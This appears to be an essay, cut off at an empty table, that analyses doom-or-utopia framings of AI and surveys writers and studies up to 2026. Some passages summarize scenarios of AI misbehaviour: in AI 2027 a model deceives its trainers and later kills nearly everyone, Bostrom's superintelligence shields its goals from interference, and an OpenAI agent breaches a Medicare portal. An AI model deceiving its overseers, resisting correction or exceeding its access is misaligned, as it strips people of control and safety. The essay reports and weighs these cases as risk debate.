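# AI as doomsday or utopia, and whether the course of a transformative technology can be reversed

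## Four claims that are often made as one

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build computer systems that do work which otherwise takes human intelligence, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. Many people expect it to become a transformative technology, changing economic and social life on the scale of the industrial revolution. Public argument about where AI leads often uses an either/or framing, with catastrophe and paradise as the only outcomes. Mudd, in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* (2026), describes these as incompatible visions: a Silicon Valley utopia where diseases are cured and work has vanished, and a disaster that people can talk about but hardly imagine. The framing often comes with the idea that nobody can change the technology's course or turn back from it later.

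Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, gave a compact version in July 2026. According to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he predicted that AI systems may surpass the sum of all human intelligence within five years, and that within ten, robots will help bring about such "amazing abundance" that money loses its meaning. In the interview transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he also thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten years, and compared their position to that of chimpanzees among humans. When the interviewer recalled his earlier estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that killer robots wipe out humanity, Musk said only that the risk is "not zero". He added about the progress of AI, "even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't."

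Those answers contain four claims. The first is extremity, that the outcome will be extremely good or extremely bad. The second is inevitability, that something will happen whatever people choose to do. The third is irreversibility, that there is no way back. The fourth is imminence, that the matter will be settled soon, which for Musk means within five to ten years.

Musk never quite claimed irreversibility, but the chimpanzee comparison suggests it, since a species that has lost control to a far cleverer one is unlikely to regain it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a more explicit conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the large companies. This person said that "we cannot stop" superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task) at this point. They saw no other path for humanity and also feared "that we might all die". Teslo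 describes the destination as the "permanent disempowerment of humanity" under a hopefully benevolent AI.

### Accepting some of the claims and rejecting others

People can hold one of these claims without holding the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, wrote the best-known recent book on AI catastrophe, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its central sentence is a conditional warning that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth will die". But the book also states, as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, an educational site of the University of Texas, that the situation is not hopeless, because superintelligence does not exist yet and "its creation can still be prevented". Yudkowsky and Soares accept extremity and irreversibility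 in full but reject inevitability. They wrote the book to recruit readers to help prevent superintelligence, which would make no sense if they thought the outcome was fixed.

They claim much less about how soon such AI will arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes in *The Problem* (2024) that it would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025), the "one easy call" is that the makers of superhuman AI would by default lose control of it, while even the next few years of progress are hard to picture.

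Readers easily lose these distinctions. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) discusses the book together with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and attributes to both the claim that superintelligence "will almost certainly destroy or render humanity obsolete within the next decade". That wording drops the book's "if" and adds a deadline. It turns a conditional warning into a dated prediction, so evidence against the date would seem to count against the warning as well.

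Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, holds nearly the opposite combination. Its essay "The future of AI is already written" argues that people do not really have a choice between building AI agents that replace workers entirely and building tools that merely help them. The essay compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, whose arrival at the bottom people can delay but not prevent. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, sums up the message as advice to join what you cannot beat. Mechanize also expects the automated world to be very good, so it claims both inevitability and extremity, but with a good outcome instead of a bad one. Its claim of inevitability does not imply imminence, because an event that people can only delay may still be a long way off.

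*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technodeterminist, accepts determinism but separates two claims in Mechanize's essay. The first is that technology determines what becomes of a society, and the second is that a highly automated world will by default be very good. It objects that Mechanize argues for the first at length but gives the second only a paragraph and a half of possibilities, without evidence. The criticism is logically fair, whatever one thinks of determinism, because even if nobody can stop full automation, it doesn't follow that people will like living with it.

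Some writers also doubt that the outcome must be extreme. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), Ball rejects the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, calls the public argument a misleading binary. It contrasts those who urge people to accept "machines of loving grace", a phrase of Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei, with the journalist Garrison Lovely, who is writing a book against the race to replace human workers. The essay argues that AI is already widely used, but that its meaning will come from the uses people design. Lovely would agree that people can still steer AI, and argues in the newsletter Obsolete (2025) that human-level AI is not inevitable. There, Lovely also lists two separate Silicon Valley convictions, that technology advances inexorably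 and that human-level AI leads to one of two futures.

Claims that AI will lead to an extreme outcome also vary in strength. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has called 10% a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and on another occasion put the existential risk above 50%. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute quotes both figures. Even the higher one leaves plenty of room for outcomes that are neither ruin nor paradise. Anyone who goes from a serious chance of disaster to the claim that AI will bring either doom or utopia must also argue that these middle outcomes are very unlikely.

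The claims overlap in one place. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so anyone who predicts one also predicts something irreversible. Other disasters need not be irreversible. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in a few years, but the population recovered over generations. The claims can also affect one another in practice without being logically connected. If superintelligence is two years away rather than twenty, for example, governments have less time to agree on preventing it, and prevention becomes less likely.

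### What is supposed to be inevitable

Many claims of inevitability rest on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Devlin (2026), in *Down with AI doom*, describes it as "the idea that technology arrives and then society adapts to it", and objects that it glosses over the people and power structures that made the decisions. Change then looks inevitable even though somebody chose it. The blog post *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* summarizes determinism as "if x, then y" and points out that it is not inherently optimistic or pessimistic.

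The formula separates the claim that x is bound to happen from the claim that y is bound to follow once x has happened. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that building superintelligence with present methods (x) would lead to extinction (y), but they regard x as a matter of choice. Musk considers AI's arrival unstoppable but thinks its dangers can be influenced, and in the same interview proposed a way to reduce them. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the leading companies would hold a call about safety every few weeks and give one another a week or two to inspect new models before release. The government would step in only if a company failed to deal with a problem that another had flagged. Musk wanted this to start "immediately".

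O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), finds a similar mixture across the industry, where technology "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. The two claims are consistent, but they are also convenient for the people making them. If superintelligence is inevitable, they can excuse building it, and if the outcome is still open, they can present themselves as indispensable. This convenience is a reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make either claim false.

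It also matters who supposedly cannot stop the technology. Musk argued partly from his own experience: OpenAI, which he co-founded as a counterweight to Google, ended up accelerating AI, and so did Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff set up. This shows how one person's attempt to alter the course of AI misfired, but it is weak evidence about what governments could do together. In September 2026, a month of calls for a slowdown, a *New York Times* editorial pointed to the control of nuclear weapons and argued that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". Mudd replied that this claim depends heavily on "once it decides to", because a society must first recognise the danger as real and urgent. Both can be right, because people may be able to prevent an outcome and still fail to do so. A forecast that they will fail is a weaker claim than that the outcome is inevitable.

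### Knowledge, use and effects

Irreversibility raises a similar difficulty, since "going back" could mean losing the knowledge of how to make a technology, ending its use, or undoing its effects on the world. Leaded petrol shows that one of these can happen without the others. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol prevents engine knock, the uneven burning of fuel that wastes power and damages engines. Filling stations began selling the mixture in 1923. For decades drivers nearly everywhere burned it, and their exhaust spread lead, which harms children's brains. Rich countries began to restrict it in the 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

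Leaded fuel is therefore no longer used, except in some cases such as small piston-engined aircraft, many of which still fly on it. The knowledge of how to make it remains in patents and textbooks, and any country with a chemical industry could return to it at any time. One reason none does is that lead ruins the catalytic converters in modern cars.

The effects were only partly reversed. Lead in the air fell soon after sales fell, and levels in children's blood dropped steeply. But the lead that settled in roadside soil is still there, and bones store the metal for decades and release it slowly. No treatment restores what adults lost if lead harmed their development in childhood.

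Of those last two kinds of damage, the lost ability can't be restored at any price. A crew can replace the contaminated soil in one garden, but doing the same along every old road in a large city would cost so much that it mostly doesn't happen. For practical purposes, irreversible changes include those that nobody can undo and those that people could undo only at a cost or delay nobody will accept. Changes of the second kind can become reversible, because what people will accept can change. In 1955, Swedish voters overwhelmingly rejected a switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. The government went ahead anyway, and in 1967, after years of preparing new signs, junctions and buses, the whole country switched in one night.

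Driving on the left also illustrates two terms from economics and history. Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small or accidental ones. An early custom about which side to keep to can decide where a country's steering wheels go two centuries later. Lock-in is a state that has become very hard to leave, even for a better alternative, and economists have built models of how a technology becomes locked in. Path dependence is hard to reconcile with inevitability, since a different accident would have led to a different outcome. It does fit with irreversibility, because a society can adopt a technology by chance and then find it too disruptive to give up.

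The same distinctions change what the slogans about AI mean. The Hoover Institution essay calls the wide use of AI a fact, but people could in principle reduce that use. When Yudkowsky and Soares say that people can still prevent superintelligence, they mean that nobody has built it yet, not that the world will forget the "current techniques" they warn about. A ban would therefore have to hold for as long as the knowledge lasted, or until someone found a safe method. The permanent disempowerment that Teslo describes is an effect, and it could persist even if people still had the power to switch the technology off and did so.

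Different evidence bears on each claim. Because nobody has yet observed a superintelligence, the evidence on extremity is mostly expert forecasts and arguments about what one could do. Inevitability can be tested against history. A single technology that people deliberately gave up refutes the general rule that they never can, though AI might still be an exception. Judging irreversibility requires records of what happened when people tried to withdraw a technology or repair its effects, and models of why technologies become hard to abandon. The evidence on imminence is measured trends in what AI systems can do and the track record of the people who extrapolate them.

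## What the texts say: from I. J. Good to the arguments of 2026

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on German naval codes during the war, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and these machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

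Good opened by saying that humanity's survival depended on building the machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century. Nobody did. In biographical notes from 1998, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines. He reversed his view without changing his argument for the explosion, which concludes only that something far cleverer than people will come to exist. Whether that is good for people depends on his condition that the machine be docile.

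Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, made the most complete version of the hopeful forecast, which combines all four claims, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that computing power grows exponentially because each generation of technology helps to build the next. He extrapolated from this growth to predict that machines would reach human level by 2029 and that a "singularity" would come in 2045, when change becomes so fast that human life is "irreversibly transformed".

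Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read a draft of the first book and responded in *Wired* in April 2000 with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy accepted most of the forecast, and expected machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day by 2030. He feared that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology might copy themselves, so that the damage from a single accident or malicious act could keep spreading, unlike the damage from a bomb. He did not think any of this was inevitable, and proposed "relinquishment", the deliberate abandonment of some lines of research, citing the American decision to give up biological weapons. Kurzweil replied that giving up whole fields would require a totalitarian state and drive the work underground, though he was willing to give up a few narrow technologies, such as machines that can reproduce in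 the open environment.

Kurzweil and Joy disagreed mainly about whether people could stop developing the technology. Kurzweil is remembered as the optimist and Joy as the pessimist, but Joy reports that Kurzweil gave humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through" and was used to being called an optimist for it.

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, explained more carefully than anyone before him why there might be only two outcomes. *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that the first system to pass human level may improve so quickly that it gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to control the world before any rival catches up. It would then protect its own goals from interference. People would inherit an enormous future if those goals suited them, but they would lose everything if the goals were even somewhat wrong, in which case, Bostrom writes, "our fate would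 be sealed". There would be no outcome in between, because nobody would be left to bargain with and there would be no second attempt. Bostrom also discusses worlds in which several systems of similar strength hold one another in check. The outcome there would not be all-or-nothing, but he doesn't find such worlds especially comforting. In 2024 he published *Deep Utopia*, about what people would do with their lives if everything went well.

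Bostrom is more guarded about inevitability than his reputation suggests. Idle Words' critical talk *Superintelligence* (2016) summed up Bostrom's book as a case that an intelligence explosion is "both dangerous and inevitable given a set of modest assumptions". One of those assumptions is that research doesn't effectively stop. Bostrom also says his argument doesn't depend on a breakthrough being near.

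### Manifestos, scenarios and essays since 2023

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with large investments in AI, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He holds that more technology can solve any material problem. He calls slowing AI down a form of murder, because people will die whom AI could have saved. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, describe the future he imagines as a cycle in which intelligence, energy and abundance reinforce one another, perhaps expanding as far as other stars. Andreessen denies being a utopian, but Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, found that he acknowledges no concerns about AI in the manifesto.

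Andreessen's manifesto tries to persuade people not to stop technology, which assumes that they could. He names the precautionary principle as an enemy because it "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire". If a principle could have done that, technological progress is not inevitable. In this respect Andreessen is close to Yudkowsky and Soares, since he too is trying to win support for one side of a choice that people have yet to make.

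The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, also allows for a good outcome. Oldenburg and Papyshev read its essay *The Problem* as warning that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would wipe out humanity, on purpose or as a side effect, and as demanding an international "off switch", but also as accepting that a properly aligned AI could be a powerful force for good. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, sharply criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for offering parables and analogies where its title leads a reader to expect evidence. Their criticism is reasonable given how certain the title sounds, but nobody can yet collect direct evidence about a superintelligence, and Mechanize's own hopeful forecast faces the same difficulty.

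*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, turns the either/or framing into a story with two endings. In both, a leading American company automates its own research, and its newest model shows signs of deceiving the people who train it. A small committee must then decide whether to carry on. In the "race" ending, it carries on, and the AI brings cures and prosperity, waits until everyone thinks it is safe, and in mid-2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee switches the suspect model off and the company builds one whose reasoning people can read. Humanity goes on to settle the solar system, but the committee's few members keep a great deal of power.

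Both endings of *AI 2027* are extreme, but neither is inevitable, since the outcome depends on one vote. The space given to each ending does not show how likely the writers think it is. According to Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Alexander puts the chance that AI extinguishes humanity between one in five and one in three. At the time of publication, the writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for the decisive advances, but their median estimates, the dates by which they thought the odds were even, were somewhat later.

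Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is the clearest example of one person who takes both the utopian and the doomsday possibilities seriously. His essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024) imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly as early as 2026, that does fifty to a hundred years of biological research in five to ten. He writes that most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad the risks could be. The development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable to him because markets drive them, but he thinks the risks depend on what people do, which is the reason he gives for usually talking about risks.

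The essay is less utopian than its title. Amodei writes that even a country of geniuses would face limits, because experiments take time, data may be missing, and laws and habits change slowly. He is much more optimistic about medicine than about politics, and sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace. The companion piece, "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), covers the dangers, including AI systems that escape control, terrorists with biological weapons and a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. In it, Amodei calls the passage through this period inevitable, but rejects the belief that doom is inevitable as both false and self-fulfilling. He also says that stopping or even substantially slowing AI is untenable. Later in 2026 he moved away from that view and argued for pacing.

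| Text | Extreme outcome | Inevitable | Irreversible | Soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Yes, survival depends on it | No | Implied | Yes, before 2000 |
| Kurzweil (1999, 2005) | Yes, probably good | Yes | Yes | 2029 and 2045 |
| Joy (2000) | Yes, bad | No | Yes | By about 2030 |
| Bostrom (2014) | Yes, good or bad | Only if research continues | Yes | No date |
| Andreessen (2023) | Yes, good | No | Not claimed | Not claimed |
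| Amodei (2024) | Yes, good if risks are managed | AI and many benefits, but not the risks | Not claimed | Perhaps from 2026 |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Yes, good or bad | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Yes, bad | No | Yes | Unsure |
| Amodei (2026) | Yes, good or bad | AI, but not the outcome | In the worst cases | Within a few years |

Kurzweil is the only writer with a yes in every column. These writers reject or restrict the claim of inevitability more often than any other, which is surprising given how often critics attribute it to them. The explanation may be that famous authors are more careful than the people who repeat their arguments.

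### Writers who expect neither

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the best-known alternative, "AI as Normal Technology", in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool which people can and should keep under control, and that its effects will arrive over decades. They don't mean that it is trivial, since they compare it to electricity and the internet. They distinguish the invention of a method from the products built on it, and both of these from adoption, which is slow. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for about forty years, until they redesigned the whole factory around the motor and retrained the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays for AI wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They criticise both utopians and dystopians for treating AI as a separate species.

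This argument contradicts three of the four claims and weakens the fourth, because slow change leaves time to correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends mainly on people and institutions changing slowly, so a model that proves a famous theorem is little evidence against it. A whole industry reorganising itself around AI in two years would be much stronger evidence.

The disagreement with *AI 2027* turned out to be smaller than it looked. In November 2025, members of both teams published a joint list of points they agree on in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until something much stronger arrives, and that a very strong general AI developed and deployed in the near future would not be normal. They differ largely in their forecasts of how likely such an AI is and when it might arrive, and much less in their underlying philosophies.

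In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) takes an OpenAI agent's breach of a portal for Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, as proof that the real threat is mundane. Korman also blames the laboratories' fixation on "a coming machine god" for making that threat worse. The breach can show that mundane dangers exist, but it can't rule out others, and someone who worries about loss of control might well cite it too.

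### Pinker and Alexander, autumn 2026

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted the doom scenarios since his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he objected that such arguments are cut off from biology, psychology and the history of technology, and that they stack one dubious assumption on another. His point about stacked assumptions is arithmetically sound, since five independent steps that are each 80% likely give a conclusion that is only about 33% likely. But a third is also the upper end of Alexander's estimate, and nobody would board an aeroplane with a one-in-three chance of crashing. Pinker's objection weakens the claim that doom is nearly certain, but has much less force against the claim that the risk is serious.

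On 20 September 2026 Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, arguing that staged debates reduce a complex issue to a dichotomy and reward clever jabs. He accepted that AI has real dangers but stood by his view that most doomer scenarios are "preposterous", including one in which an AI uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips.

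Alexander (2026) answered on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He took up four arguments, beginning with the objection that writers on superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that its knowledge of the world must come from observation and experiment. Alexander replied that he needs no theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the plain sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent again, and that nobody has a good reason to expect the improvement to stop just short of the human level.

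Alexander also reviews Pinker's record of predictions. In 2022 the two took part in a wider debate about language models that could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds one. Pinker guessed that larger models would not get past such failures. GPT-4 did, and Alexander notes that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On whether intelligence is a single quantity, he cites studies in which animals that do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He observes the same pattern in AI models, where the best translators also write the best sonnets.

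Alexander was clearly right that the models would keep improving. What he shows about general ability also makes it hard to accept the claim in Rehak's *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2025) that every existing system, including large language models, is useful only within a specific task area. Pinker's argument about knowledge holds up better. However clever a system is, it may have to wait for cells to grow or for a trial to finish, and Amodei says much the same in his hopeful essay. That limits how fast an AI could transform or ruin the world, but it doesn't settle whether a system with such limits could still be fatal.

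In his long answer of 23 November, Pinker opened with *AI 2027*'s account of the end of the world and remarked that the most likely year was about six weeks away. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the novelist's voice, Pinker dismissed Alexander's percentages as "moods with decimal points". Robbins also noticed that, despite the tone of the exchange, both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. So two of the most prominent opponents in the argument about doom agree that people can still influence the outcome, though they disagree over how extreme it could be.

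### The religious reading

Some critics explain the two outcomes differently, saying that the forecasts restate religious ideas in technical terms. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made this argument in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), drawing mainly on the popular books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Geraci compared them with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Those texts describe a world split between good and evil, in which the faithful feel out of place. They promise that a perfect world will soon replace this one, and that believers will enter it in new, incorruptible bodies. In Moravec and Kurzweil, the split is between the mind and the body, which forgets and dies. The new world is purely computational, and people enter it by copying their minds into machines. Geraci added that such promises bring robotics researchers money and prestige.

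The resemblance to religious prophecy is real, but it fits some texts much better than others. Kurzweil gives a date, promises a new body and writes with certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no paradise for the faithful, and the catastrophe they predict happens only if people choose to build superintelligent AI. A treaty could prevent it, which would be strange for a prophesied apocalypse. Amodei uses the comparison to warn his own side, asking people who worry about AI not to think about its risks in a quasi-religious way.

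Even a perfect resemblance to scripture would not show that a forecast is false. Idle Words describes a worry before the first atomic test in 1945 that the explosion might start a reaction in the nitrogen of the air and set the whole atmosphere on fire. The physicists at Los Alamos worked through the reaction, found a satisfactory margin of safety and went ahead. If the calculation had come out the other way, the idea's likeness to the Book of Revelation would have been no reason to go ahead with the test. In the same decade, the prediction that one weapon could destroy a city sounded just as biblical, and it was true.

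The religious reading can suggest where to look for mistakes. People who hold a belief partly for the comfort or drama it gives them are likely to be careless about dates, and to move the date when it passes. They may also neglect dull possibilities between salvation and ruin. Readers can check a text for these faults, and Good's and Kurzweil's dates are fair targets. Idle Words adds that in 1945 the physicists could trust their answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. No comparable theory of machine intelligence exists, which should trouble people who are sure of safety as much as people who are sure of doom.

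### Counting texts

All of these works are famous, which makes them a poor sample for judging how common the either/or framing is. That would require counting the texts that use it in a large, representative set. Several studies come close to doing this.

In the oldest, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied *New York Times* coverage from 1986 to 2016. They paid online workers to rate paragraphs that mention AI for optimism and pessimism and to mark specific hopes and fears. The newspaper wrote far more about AI after 2009, and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. Worries about losing control of AI grew in the later years, as did hopes for health care. This is useful history from before ChatGPT, but the same pattern would appear if the hopes and fears were in separate articles, none of which presented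 the future as a choice between two extremes.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on by far the largest body of text, with 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts up to April 2023, all containing terms such as "chatbot" or "machine learning". A program turned each word into a point in a space of many dimensions, where words used in similar contexts lie close together, and identified clusters as topics, which the researchers named. The words nearest to a Twitter topic they named "existential risk" are "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out".

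On Twitter, at least, people used words about utopia in much the same contexts as words about extinction. The method can't show whether they used both in the same tweet, or whether they were endorsing the choice between utopia and extinction or mocking it. Anthis and colleagues do track how prevalent their topics were over time, but a topic includes any discussion of its subject, so an article explaining why extinction is unlikely would also count towards it.

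Their interviews bear more directly on the doomsday-or-utopia framing. They interviewed 44 people who work with AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, including 13 who took part both times. On moral questions, these people tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, and seldom both. One software engineer said that he switches off completely when he hears words like "catastrophic". Others made a modest claim of inevitability, expecting developers to go on building ever larger models whether that was good or bad.

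Anthis and colleagues don't report how many participants showed this tendency. They recruited participants through LinkedIn events, half of them lived in the United States, and one researcher coded all the transcripts. One-sidedness also differs from the either/or framing, since someone who talks only about benefits may expect moderate ones. If half of a profession speaks only of benefits and the other half only of risks, an outsider will hear a debate between two extremes, although no single person has described the future as a choice between them.

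The researchers also suggest how careful messages could turn into crude ones. Someone says that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate it strictly, but listeners remember only the first half, which excites investors. Their example is Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has described Yudkowsky, the most persistent opponent of building such systems, as critical to the decision to start the company. They offer this as an interpretation for others to test.

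For executives, Pérez-Urbina did count something. He identified 19 people with great power over AI, among them the heads of the largest AI companies and partners in the venture capital firms that fund them. He then looked for essays, opinion pieces and book chapters of at least 750 words since 2017, and ended up with fourteen texts, two each by seven people, including both of Andreessen's essays on AI and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace". He labelled individual sentences, for example as promising a utopian future or as presenting technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. For each text he worked out a score:

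adherence = P − A

balance = min(P, A) / (P + A)

P counts statements that express or support excessive trust in technology, and A counts statements that go against it. Both are measured per thousand words, with the more central kinds of statement counted double. A text with P = 10 and A = 5 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third, so it favours technology but also contains a fair amount of the opposing view.

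Ten of the fourteen texts combine the promise of a better or utopian future with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable driver. In thirteen, the writer acknowledges risks but then manages, justifies or resolves the concern in a way that favours technology. This is the best evidence available that extreme predictions and claims of inevitability occur together on the hopeful side of the public argument.

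This result should be treated with some caution. The label for utopia also covers sentences that only expect technology to make the world better, which is a common view of technologies such as vaccines. The label for inevitability covers "main" as well as "inevitable". One person chose the weights and did the coding, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind are missing because they had published nothing long enough. The evidence is weak for Pérez-Urbina's claim that positions polarised after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. The most extreme scores in both directions come from late 2023 onwards, but ten of the fourteen texts date from after the launch, so most of the extremes would probably have fallen in that period anyway. A firmer result is that five of the seven people became more favourable to technology between their earlier and later texts. Because no label covers catastrophe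 as such, the study cannot detect an either/or framing even where there is one.

Oldenburg and Papyshev examine only three texts, each representing a camp: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) *The Problem* for those who fear extinction, Andreessen's manifesto for those who want to go faster, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) for critics of present-day harms. They conclude that each camp presents the course of technology as predetermined, and that this narrows what governments consider doing. Their own readings do not support this conclusion very well, because by their account MIRI wants a global halt or strict controls, and DAIR sees AI as something that communities can reshape or refuse. They are more convincing when they report Bareis and Katzenbach's earlier comparison of national AI strategies, which found that China, the United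 States, France and Germany all describe AI as an inevitable and disruptive force. This suggests that governments may be more inclined than campaigners to present AI as inevitable.

Rehak lists the portrayal of AI as a bringer of utopia or dystopia among a dozen common narratives, and says he is highlighting examples rather than surveying the field. So there is good evidence that this framing has appeared in several places over many years, but no measurement of how common it is. A study by Gilardi and colleagues, mentioned by Anthis and colleagues, may come closest to offering a way to measure it. The study sorts news about AI into four narratives, one of which is "balanced risks". Counting how often journalists use that narrative compared with the other three would at least show how much they neglect the middle ground.

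### Present harms and future risks

People often confuse this dispute with another. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems for six months. Over 30,000 people signed it, but many specialists in AI policy objected strongly. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the result as an emerging conflict of identities between people most concerned about AI's existing social effects and those most concerned about what powerful AI might do later.

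This division is over which harms deserve attention, and it is separate from the choice between doom and utopia. A critic of biased policing software may be deeply pessimistic without expecting human extinction. DAIR, for instance, wants technology that serves marginalised communities, and it rejects both Andreessen's abundance and the extinction scenarios. The two concerns are compatible, since a government can regulate hiring software and the largest models in the same year. But the two sides compete for money and press coverage, and that competition is behind one version of the charge that talk of doom is a commercial trick.

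### The charge that doom is marketing

Many people share Ball's view that the industry itself imposed the story of AI destroying humanity. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) distinguishes three versions. Companies may talk about extinction to promote their products, since an AI that could kill everyone must also be good enough for office work. They may want to distract people from plagiarism and water use. Or they may hope for rules so strict that only a few large firms can operate.

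There is some evidence of a commercial interest in extreme talk, though it is stronger for hope than for fear. An executive who promises unheard-of prosperity gives investors a reason to pay for data centres now, and Pérez-Urbina argues that talk of utopia and inevitability is combined for this purpose. When executives raise a danger, they usually offer more technology as the remedy, which their companies sell. But he also found that 18 of the 19 leaders he studied did not sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause. They may have had many reasons for not signing, but if fear were the industry's main sales technique, more of them might have signed.

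Alexander replies by pointing to who believes in the danger and how long they have believed in it. Most of the AI researchers in a 2024 survey of 1,580 people put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more, and most of them worked in universities. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology. Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, at OpenAI, he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avert an arms race, and a senior colleague kept asking how that would help raise money. Meanwhile, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

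This shows that companies didn't invent the fear to sell products, but it doesn't show that the fear is commercially harmless or that companies repeat it for pure motives. A person who believes that AI will be overwhelmingly powerful has reason both to dread it and to found a company, and Altman's remark about Yudkowsky suggests that this belief has led to both. Commercial motives better explain which messages get money and attention than where those messages came from.

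People who dismiss the danger face the same suspicion. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that industry insiders and political groups are promoting a campaign against those who warn about AI. He describes long threads "exposing" them and tabloid articles that look planted, and says the campaign has found sympathy in the White House. He grants that well-funded groups also support the warnings. Anyone who discounts a claim because somebody profits from it must therefore discount most of what the public hears about AI, including the reassurance.

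## Surveys: are experts and the public split into two camps?

Surveys ask many people the same question, so they can test the impression famous essays can give that everyone who thinks about AI is either hopeful or terrified. Opinion is polarised when some people are nearly sure of catastrophe and others are nearly sure of a good outcome, and ambivalent when each person gives weight to both. Polarised and ambivalent groups can have the same average, as three invented groups of ten people show.

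| Group | What its members expect | Average probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
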